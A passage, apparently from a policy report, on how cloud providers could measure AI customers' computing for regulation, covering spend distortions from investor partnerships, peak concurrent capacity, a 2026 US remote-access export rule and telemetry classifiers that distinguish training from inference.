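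A commitment can also produce spend without any computing. Microsoft explains that a customer who commits to usage in return for a lower price still pays for whatever it doesn't use. Unlike an empty reserved server, an unused spending commitment may have no chips reserved for the customer, so it adds to the customer's spend but not to its accelerator-hours.

Some of an AI company's spend may pay for things other than computing power, such as storing large amounts of training data, moving it between regions and technical support. FOCUS sorts charges into categories such as compute, storage and networking, which makes most of these charges easy to remove. Support is harder to remove because providers often charge for it as a percentage of the rest of the bill. The price of a GPU server also includes its ordinary processors, memory, local disks and network connection, and the bill doesn't list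 these separately from the GPUs.

Resale adds a margin to what the customer spends. SemiAnalysis describes hyperscalers that rent a cluster from a neocloud and pass it on to an AI laboratory for a share of the revenue. If the neocloud charged $2.35 per H100-hour and the hyperscaler added 10%, the laboratory would pay $2.59. A regulator that added the two companies' bills together would get $4.94 and count the same chip twice. FOCUS has separate columns for the company that sells a service, the company whose infrastructure it runs on and the company that sends the invoice, which should help to find such duplicates. But if the seller doesn't disclose whose infrastructure it uses, its own name goes in the first two columns.

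### Computing in exchange for shares

The largest AI developers often rent from companies that have invested in them. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about three such partnerships. The staff report a year later compiled the amounts that the press and the companies had made public:

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
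|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, not counting any commitment made with the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this circular spending because much of the provider's investment returns to it as payment for cloud services. According to the reported figures, Anthropic had agreed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. One provider said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

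Circular spending matters less for measuring computing than it may for valuing the companies involved. If a provider buys shares in a developer for cash and the developer then rents chips at the price other customers pay, the invoice reflects its usage as accurately as any other customer's. The measurement is distorted only when the developer gives shares in place of part of the payment.

Suppose a provider takes shares in a developer, which then uses 2.5 million H100-hours. Other customers pay $4 per hour.

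| What the developer gets for its shares | What the invoice shows | Billed cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in cash | 2.5 million hours at $4 | $10 million |
| $10 million in cloud credits | 2.5 million hours at $4, less a $10 million credit | 0 |
| A price of $1 per hour | 2.5 million hours at $1 | $2.5 million |

In the second case, anyone who reads the invoice's individual lines can see what happened. The third is harder to detect because the invoice looks complete, and only a comparison with other customers' prices would show that the developer paid a quarter of the usual amount. The FTC's staff found that some discounts for AI partners were much larger than certain discounts the providers advertised. The staff did not compare the partners' discounts with those that other large customers negotiate privately, so it is unclear how much of the discount resulted from the investment.

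Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also received a share of OpenAI's future profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. In its filing for the quarter ending in September 2024, Microsoft reported total funding commitments of $13 billion. A later filing showed that it had paid $11.6 billion of this by September 2025.

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, so it records its share of OpenAI's losses as part of "other income and expense". It records its sales of cloud services to OpenAI separately, as revenue. Neither entry shows the number of computing hours or the price per hour.

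Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That would buy 125 billion H100-hours at $2 per hour, or 62.5 billion at $4. The purchases are spread over several years, so the total can't be used to estimate OpenAI's usage in any particular 90 days.

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon valued these investments at their estimated market price and mentioned a separate commercial arrangement, mainly for AWS cloud services. The arrangement includes Amazon's own chips, such as Trainium, whose later generations Anthropic has helped develop. If Amazon passes on some of the savings from designing its own chips, a dollar Anthropic spends buys more computing than a dollar spent on H100s, even before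 any discount.

Providers can offer these partners low prices because they receive other things in return. Depending on the partnership, these have included access to the developer's models, feedback on the provider's chips and information about what AI companies would need in the future. One provider also reasoned in an internal document that the risk was small, since it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The cloud invoice doesn't include the value of any of this.

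Revenue sharing can distort spend in the opposite direction from a discount. When a developer pays its provider a share of its sales, the money buys no computing, so a provider that added up everything it received from the developer would overestimate the developer's usage. Press reports said that the partnerships contained revenue-sharing agreements, and internal documents confirmed this for several of them.

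### Pricing all usage at list

The provider could correct most of these distortions by pricing all of the customer's metered usage at list price. Negotiated discounts, credits, advance payments and shares would then not affect the total.

The provider should add up the list cost column for usage lines only. In FOCUS, a promotional credit has the same negative value in that column as on the invoice, so the customer's list total of $75.35 million, which includes the credit, is still $2 million too low. An advance purchase can also have a list cost, on top of the list cost of the usage it covers, and including both would count the same computing twice.

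Spot capacity needs another adjustment. A provider may sell it as a separate product whose published price is already low, as in the example. If the on-demand price of an A100 is $3, the provider should use that instead of $1. The corrected total is:

| Chip | Accelerator-hours | On-demand list price | List-price total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8,847,360 | $7 | 61.93 |
| B200 | 1,080,000 | $14 | 15.12 |
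| A100 | 300,000 | $3 | 0.90 |
| Total | 10,227,360 | | 77.95 |

This figure would not depend on when the customer paid or how well it negotiated. But it measures accelerator-hours weighted by price and no longer measures spend, since nobody paid that amount. Dividing it by the H100's price of $7 gives 11.1 million weighted accelerator-hours, where an hour on an H100 counts as 1, on a B200 as 2 and on an A100 as 0.43.

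The result is close to the 11.4 million H100-equivalent hours from peak throughput, partly because the invented list prices are roughly proportional to the chips' speeds. Real prices are less stable. Tunguz's figures imply that the price of a B200 rose from 1.14 to 1.57 times that of an H200 in six weeks, although neither chip became faster.

List prices also differ between providers. The same hours on H100s would count for 61% more at Google Cloud's $11.06 than at AWS's $6.88. When AWS cut its H100 price by 44%, the list-price total of a customer using only H100s would also have fallen by 44%, even if the customer's usage had not changed. A regulator could solve both problems by publishing one fixed price for each chip, for all providers to use in these totals. But it would still have to maintain a table of chips, and peak throughput would be a better basis for that table than price.

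The method also loses much of the benefit of an audit, because a customer may never look at a list-price total that it doesn't have to pay. Some data is also missing. Microsoft says its older billing data has no list cost column for customers on enterprise agreements, so the provider would have to calculate it by multiplying list price by quantity. Whole-building leases and other individually negotiated contracts may have no list price.

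List prices remain useful for services whose use isn't measured in accelerator-hours. A provider can value each customer's tokens at list price and compare the totals across token customers. Combining these totals with chip rentals would be harder, because the price of a token also includes the cost of developing the model and the provider's profit on it.

For chip rentals, spend is most useful for ruling out small customers before anyone builds a full usage ledger. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours at the 16-bit peak. At Nebius's lowest price of $0.79 per H100-hour, that would cost about $2.2 million, or $1.1 million if the customer used 8-bit numbers. A provider can safely rule out an H100 customer that spent less than $1.1 million, provided it has added back any credits, spread advance payments over the usage they cover and checked that the customer didn't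 get an even lower price. The example customer spent about $42 million before its credit, so its provider would still need to count the chips.

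## Measuring peak concurrent capacity

Peak concurrent capacity is the only one of the four measures that distinguishes a customer that held 30,000 H100s for three days from one that held 1,000 for all 90 days. The first customer had enough chips for a frontier training run, but would have needed to keep them much longer to complete one.

### Why a large training run needs many chips at once

A developer with a small cluster could in principle train a very large model by taking longer. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that takes several years will finish behind competitors that started later.

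Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, the result of a run lasting L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. The best length is about 11 months for a threefold improvement per year (g ≈ 1.1) and about seven and a half months for a fivefold improvement. Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning in 2022 and concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would produce worse results than runs that started later.

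Actual runs have often been much shorter. DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 chips work out to 54 days.

Once the time is fixed, the number of chips follows from the formula for operations:

chips needed = operations ÷ (peak throughput × utilization × time in seconds)

To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on H100s at 40% utilization, a developer would need 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000), or about 32,500 chips. At 30% utilization it would need about 43,300, and at 50% about 26,000. With B200s at 40%, it would need about 14,300.

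| Operations | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 90 days | H100s for 180 days | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 9,800 | 3,250 | 1,630 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 97,500 | 32,500 | 16,300 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 975,000 | 325,000 | 163,000 | 80,000 |

A capacity threshold depends on an assumption about how long a developer is willing to wait. A regulator that sets the threshold at 32,500 H100-equivalents to catch runs of 10²⁶ operations will miss a developer that spreads the same work over six months.

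Peak capacity also gives earlier notice than a running total. A customer that rents 32,500 H100s reaches 10²⁶ operations after about three months, but the provider knows how many chips the customer has on the first day, and usually earlier, when the customer signs the contract.

### Cluster sizes in 2025 and 2026

The largest clusters now far exceed 32,500 H100s. In 2025, xAI said Colossus, its Memphis cluster, had 200,000 GPUs. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips in operation. Crusoe, which is building a site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, designed each of the site's eight buildings for up to 50,000 GB200 GPUs, with completion planned for 2026.

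| Cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents | Days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 2,048 | 1,429 |
| Example customer's reserved block | 4,096 H100 | 4,096 | 714 |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 16,384 | 179 |
| Colossus, 2025 | about 200,000, mostly H100 and H200 | about 200,000 | 15 |
| Project Rainier, 2025 | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | about 330,000 | 9 |
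| Abilene, as planned for 2026 | up to 400,000 GB200 | about 1 million | 3 |

The last column assumes that every chip works on one job, but the owners of the biggest clusters probably run several jobs at once. Most of the chip counts come from the companies themselves. Even so, a provider wouldn't need an exact count to recognize a customer on the scale of Project Rainier. Precise definitions matter for customers with thousands or tens of thousands of chips, because a different way of counting could move them across a threshold.

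### Reserved or running chips

In the one-hour extract from the example customer's bill, 256 of its 4,096 reserved H100s had no server running. These chips count toward the customer's peak, as they do toward its accelerator-hours, because the customer held them. Counting only running chips would come closer to measuring the work the customer did, which the estimate of operations already covers.

Chips in a reservation that starts next month don't belong in this period's peak because the customer can't use them yet, but the provider could list them separately as a warning. An unused spending commitment with no chips set aside for the customer should not count at all.

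The provider also has to avoid adding together peaks from different moments. The example customer held at most 1,000 B200s and at most 600 A100s. Using the weights from 16-bit peak throughput, its capacity would be 4,096 + 2,275 + 189 = 6,560 H100-equivalents if both peaks occurred at once, but 6,371 if it had no A100s while it held the 1,000 B200s. To find the real peak, the provider has to add up the chips held at each moment, using the start and stop times in the scheduler's logs. If the logs show 200 A100s at the busiest moment, the peak is 6,434.

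### A moment or a longer interval

Electricity companies have long charged large customers for their peak power as well as their total energy use. The energy charge depends on the kilowatt-hours a customer uses in a month. A separate demand charge depends on the customer's highest average power, in kilowatts, over a single metering interval, commonly 15 minutes.

Suppose one workshop draws 10 kilowatts continuously for a 30-day month, and another draws 100 kilowatts for 72 hours and nothing the rest of the month. Both use 7,200 kilowatt-hours, so they pay the same energy charge. A demand charge of $15 per kilowatt of peak draw adds $150 to the first workshop's bill and $1,500 to the second's. The utility charges for the peak because it has to build wires and transformers big enough to carry it.

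Averaging over 15 minutes keeps very short surges from affecting the bill much. A motor that draws an extra 500 kilowatts for five seconds at startup raises the 15-minute average by less than 3 kilowatts. The interval suits the equipment because a transformer can tolerate a brief overload but heats up during a long one.

Training takes weeks, so an interval for accelerators could be much longer. A customer that held 32,500 H100s for one day would complete only about 1% of a 10²⁶-operation run. With invented averages for the busiest day and week, the example customer's peak would be:

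| Interval | H100s | B200s | A100s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest moment | 4,096 | 1,000 | 200 | 6,434 |
| Busiest day, on average | 4,096 | 800 | 200 | 5,979 |
| Busiest week, on average | 4,096 | 650 | 180 | 5,632 |
| All 90 days, on average | 4,096 | 500 | 139 | 5,277 |

As the averaging interval gets longer, the peak comes closer to restating the customer's total accelerator-hours. The 90-day average is the customer's 11.4 million H100-equivalent hours divided by the 2,160 hours in the period. A week seems a reasonable compromise. It is long enough that a short test or a busy afternoon for a chatbot has little effect on the peak, and short enough for the provider to notice a training run near its start.

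### One network or all sites

Chips that train a model together exchange results at nearly every step, so developers usually put them on a single fast network, called a fabric. Ordinary H100 servers in large clusters have a 400-gigabit-per-second network link for each of their eight GPUs. Chips on separate fabrics can also work together, but the connection between fabrics is slower, which makes large training runs harder.

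If the example customer's H100s are on one fabric and its B200s and A100s are elsewhere, its largest single-fabric capacity is 4,096 H100-equivalents, 36% less than its peak concurrent capacity across all sites. The single-fabric figure is the better estimate of the largest conventional training run the customer could do. The total also covers training methods that span sites and inference services deliberately spread over several regions.

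A provider can easily report both a customer's total and the number of chips on its largest fabric, because it built the network and knows which servers are on each fabric. A regulator would still have to decide which figure to compare with the threshold. Using only the largest fabric would ignore a customer with 30,000 H100s in each of five places. Using the total would treat that customer like one with 150,000 in a single cluster.

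### The 2023 cluster test

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the government. The requirement covered clusters housed in one data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

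Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, or about 11,100 B200s at 4 bits. The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without fixing a numerical precision, so the number of chips needed could vary by a factor of nine depending on the chip and precision.

This capacity threshold was high. A cluster just large enough to qualify would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization, and one a third as fast could do so in 90 days. The order relied on a separate test, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to cover developers with smaller clusters.

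It also measured clusters rather than customers. A provider would have had to report a qualifying cluster even if hundreds of customers shared it. The government would have learned from the report where a frontier training run could take place, but not who could start one.

The figures were provisional. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed to keep the computing threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, raise the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and collect reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

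### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set a capacity threshold for rented chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule addresses a gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023, which let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips they could not buy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models.

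The rule is an export control and does not create a general due diligence tier. It applies to restricted companies, which have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the export-control scores (speed times bit length) of all the controlled chips in a group.

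The National Law Review (2026) converted the threshold into numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Combined 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Customers who rent B300s reach the threshold with a third less 16-bit computing power, because TPP uses the chip's faster 4-bit rating. A customer that rents whole racks of 72 GPUs could have four GB200 racks or three GB300 racks without exceeding the threshold.

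The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive per year without a license. That allowance applied to chip shipments, so it would not have limited how many installed chips a customer could rent. The Commerce Department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally repeals it.

A data center operator that starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold needs a license, even if it imported its chips legally and never moves them, because the rule treats the change of use as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Operators that were already above the threshold must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February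 17, 2027.

Exporters also have to ask foreign data centers how they check their customers' ownership. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the concern before going ahead. A data center that doesn't keep adequate records could therefore have trouble buying chips even if it has no restricted customers.

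### Contracted, assigned or used

The rule's threshold applies when a data center "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Suppose a restricted company has signed a contract for 1,000 H100s. The provider has assigned it 700 so far, and the company is running work on 500.

| Reading of "access" | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 1,000 | 15.8 million | yes |
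| Assigned | 700 | 11.1 million | no |
| Used | 500 | 7.9 million | no |

These words do not specify which of the three readings applies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule leaves "remote access" undefined. The "used" reading seems the least likely, because a company has access to an idle chip that it can start at any time, and TPP is a rating that doesn't depend on how heavily a chip is used. The words "will provide" suggest that the other 300 chips count as soon as the provider expects to deliver them. On that reading, the provider would need to act when it signs the contract.

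Lawyers' descriptions of the rule also suggest that it concerns capacity rather than use. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to aggregate capacity, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) to accessible computing power. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the TPP as "made available" to restricted companies, and notes that customers may share computing resources and that work can move between connected sites. If a customer can draw on any of 10,000 shared H100s but never gets more than 100 at once, it is unclear whether the customer has access to 100 or 10,000. A firm limit on how many chips the customer can use at once would support the lower figure.

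The threshold condition also has no minimum duration, so, read literally, it covers a restricted company that has 758 H100s for an hour. A provider following this rule would be wise to count the peak itself rather than average it over a longer interval, the way an electricity meter would.

The transition for existing customers applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a phrase the rule doesn't define separately. WilmerHale thinks the Commerce Department probably means the same 12 million TPP.

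### Which sites and customers to combine

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", a term that covers facilities networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole" (quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A restricted company with 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand would have about 6.3 million TPP at each site. If the sites are linked, the total of 12.7 million exceeds the threshold.

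The 2023 order required a fast network within a single data center. The definition of linked data centers includes both digital and physical links, and the part lawyers quote has no minimum speed. Many cloud companies already spread work and copy data across regions, so the definition could cover much of a large provider's network, including sites whose connections would be too slow for ordinary training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

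The rule also doesn't clearly resolve whether to combine the computing power of separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. The rule's summary refers to supplying "companies" with computing power, which suggests a combined total, but its background section refers to "an entity", which suggests one total per customer. Until the department clarifies this, adding all restricted customers together is the safer method. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key subjects for public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

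Indirect access makes the count even harder. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the data center to train models for a restricted company, helps train that company's models, or supplies it with models. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s and sells access to its chatbot to hundreds of clients, one of them Chinese. The provider's records show that the Singaporean company rents 2,000 chips, but not what share of them serves the Chinese client, and it isn't clear whether the rule would count that share or all 2,000. The provider would at least have to ask the Singaporean company who its clients are.

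### Exceptions and limits

The license requirement doesn't apply to computing power provided only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Companies must design and use the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that also generates new text, images or other content doesn't qualify.

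A restricted retailer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s for recommendations without a license, but would lose the exception if it trained a chatbot on them at night. The provider couldn't tell the difference by counting chips, so it would have to rely on what the customer says or on evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing.

According to the National Law Review, the rule's text also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because renting chips there involves no export. A Chinese company could avoid the rule by renting in Virginia instead of Malaysia. ChinaTalk expects the Commerce Department to clarify this.

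An older control, from 2023, uses a customer's share of a data center's computing power instead of an amount. The department now says that this control already required a license for chips sent to a data center where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. Providers need to check both the share and the amount, because a customer can exceed one limit but not the other. A restricted company with 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s would be above 50% but below 12 million TPP, while one with 1,000 of 100,000 would be above 12 million TPP but have only 1% of the total.

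Courts may also change the rule, or it may go largely unenforced. WilmerHale questions whether the department has legal authority for all of it. The department had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Congress has not passed that bill. ChinaTalk considers the rule a strong tool but is unsure whether the government will enforce it.

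### What a high or low peak can mean

A large peak, like a large total, doesn't show that a customer is training a model. At the MLPerf rate for DeepSeek R1, the 334 B200s that exceed the US threshold would produce about 2.4 million tokens per second, which a popular chatbot could need at its busiest. A customer that runs hundreds of small experiments at once could also have a high peak.

These cases may fall within the US rule's purpose, since the Bureau of Industry and Security states that it aims to limit computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models. But a threshold meant to find only developers of frontier models would include many inference services by mistake, and the provider would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

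A customer with a small peak can still perform a large amount of computation over a long enough period. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a single model. They would need about 386 days to reach that threshold and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. ChinaTalk reasonably calls 758 H100s a very small cluster by current standards.

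Such a cluster can still train a capable model. 758 H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V3 in about 146 days at the same efficiency, and 334 B200s could train the larger *Thomson* model in 11 days. A threshold of 12 million TPP makes frontier training impractical for clusters below it, but they could still train models that were near the frontier two years ago.

A regulator that wanted to catch slower frontier runs could base its threshold on the longest run a developer is likely to attempt instead of on 90 days. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 15 months takes about 6,400 H100s at 40% utilization, a fifth of the 32,500 needed for a 90-day run. Many more inference services would exceed this lower threshold. The example customer would exceed it if measured at its busiest moment (6,434 H100-equivalents) but not if measured over its busiest week (5,632), so the choice of interval would determine whether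 the provider has to look more closely.

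## Separating training from inference

The example customer could exceed 10²⁵ operations in 90 days without training a model. If all its chips served users at 25% utilization, close to what eight B200s achieved on DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf, they would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a model of R1's size to process about 137 trillion tokens. The thresholds of the EU and the American states concern training, so none of this would count toward them. A provider that knows only the total number of operations can't tell whether a customer is a developer with legal duties or a company with a popular chatbot.

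### How AI companies divide their computing

Even at companies that train large models, the final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of computing spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs at three companies with each company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D). They estimated the cost of the runs by converting the operations used to train each model into GPU-hours and assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

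| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%.

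Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took at most another 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

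The 27% counts only computing for customers, so it leaves out a company's own use of its model, which is also inference. Financial accounts divide computing by who benefits from it, whereas a training threshold depends on what the chips were doing.

If a customer spent 66% of its computing budget on R&D, and 9.6% of that on final runs, the final runs would account for about 6% of the total. Six percent of the example customer's central estimate of 1.62 × 10²⁵ operations is about 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. This calculation combines figures from two companies and assumes that operations are proportional to spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the operations is probably somewhat higher.

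A customer's total computing use can also grow while its largest training run shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. By contrast, a start-up that rents a cluster for one training run and then returns it may use nearly all its computing for that run. Industry averages therefore can't replace evidence about the particular customer.

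### What a provider can observe

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass, an exchange of results between chips and an update of the parameters. In ordinary large-scale training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. Inference has no step shared by all the chips, because requests arrive at different times and each copy of the model answers its own requests.

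A large training run lasts weeks or months, but an inference service can stay up for years, so length alone is weak evidence. Interruptions are more useful, because a chip failure in training usually stops the whole job, which restarts from the last saved version of the model, while in an inference service the other copies of the model keep running. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every 2.8 hours. If thousands of chips repeatedly stop computing within seconds of each other, they are probably training together.

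An inference service needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, often a single server, and grows by adding copies. The example customer's 512 H100 servers could each run a separate copy of a chatbot, or work in step to train one model. The invoice would be the same in both cases, so the provider needs evidence that the servers are coordinating, which it can get from network traffic and power use.

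Regular traffic across a whole cluster is better evidence of training than a high volume on any one link. In training, several copies of the model usually work on different data and average their proposed changes at each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per change, each copy's changes total 140 billion bytes. With a common exchange method, each copy sends about twice that amount per step. Inference can also produce heavy traffic among the chips that share one copy, and some services send users' caches from servers that process prompts to servers that generate answers. But separate copies used for inference have little reason to exchange data with one another.

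**Power rhythm.** *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second in large training runs. Power is high while the chips calculate and drops while they exchange results. If the 4,096 H100s draw 700 watts each and their power drops by 30% in every exchange, the total swings by about 860 kilowatts. If the 512 servers fluctuated by the same amount independently, most of the changes would cancel out, leaving a typical swing of about 38 kilowatts. Inference also has short cycles, but the mix of requests changes at every step, so the cycles don't add up to a steady rhythm. To detect the training rhythm, a provider needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second. A meter that records one-minute averages would miss it.

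Training typically uses around 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the model, the proposed changes to it and the running averages that guide the updates, whereas inference can use two or fewer. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,120 gigabytes for training and 140 for inference. However, an inference server fills its spare memory with users' caches, so both kinds of job may use nearly all the memory available.

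How fast a chip reads its memory helps distinguish training from inference. *Penrose* (2025), a paper on monitoring GPUs, includes a recording of Llama-3-405B in which the tensor units were about 60% active and the memory 22% active while the model read a prompt. While it wrote its answer, the tensor units were 6% active and the memory 49% active. Writing text is therefore easy to distinguish from training, which keeps the tensor units busy. Reading prompts is harder to distinguish, and a service that mostly summarizes long documents could have average activity levels close to those of a training run.

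The most direct evidence of training would be a change in the model's parameters, since ordinary inference does not change them. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers had no way to observe such a change.

A chatbot constantly exchanges messages with its users, while a training cluster can run for long periods with little contact with the internet. Both may still transfer little data. At about four bytes per token, the B200 server in the MLPerf test would send out only 0.23 megabytes of text per second. Reading 15 trillion training tokens over 90 days takes about 8 megabytes per second for a whole cluster. The provider would learn more from the number and timing of separate connections than from the amount of data transferred.

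**Daily demand.** People use chatbots more when they are awake and business services more on weekdays, while training continues through the night at nearly the same level. The example customer's B200s, which averaged 500 and peaked at 1,000, would fit a service whose load varies with user demand, and the constant block of H100s would fit training. But a worldwide service has smaller daily swings, and a company that processes stored documents in bulk may have none. A provider also has to look at chip activity, because customers often keep reserved servers running when demand is low.

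### Classification experiments

None of these signals is conclusive alone, so researchers have trained software to combine them. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers record known workloads on each type of large cluster they offer, then use the recordings to set rules or train a classifier. At the time, the best evidence that this could work came from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes labelled data from the cluster, which includes processor and GPU use, memory use and temperature. The classifiers had to use this data to tell ten neural network designs apart, so their success is little evidence that software can separate training from inference.

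Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine standard counters, including power, temperature, memory use and chip activity, could be used to tell training from inference. They read the counters once a second and gave the readings to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The workloads included image recognition, language models with up to 70 billion parameters, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

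In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a single sensor clamped around a GPU's power cables to take about ten million readings per second. They tested their random forest on language models that were not in its training data. Training was identifiable mainly by a brief dip in power during the parameter update, when the chip mostly waits for memory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a classifier only on recordings of permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data for a whole data center and a method that tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down.

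| Experiment | Data | What it distinguished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud | 3,430 jobs, over 17,000 GPU recordings | ten network designs | 95% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models | training or anything else | 98.2% accuracy; 1.1% of training missed; 3.06% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
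| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | permitted work or anything else | at least 99.9% of training flagged; false positives of 0.6% when writing text and 0.1% when idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated data center power | training or inference as the main job | at least 96% of training detected; 1% false alarms |

Even a classifier this accurate can be wrong about many of the recordings it flags as training if training is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings come from training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 of them and wrongly flag 29 others, so 37% of its flags would be wrong. In their own data, more than 60% of the runs were training.

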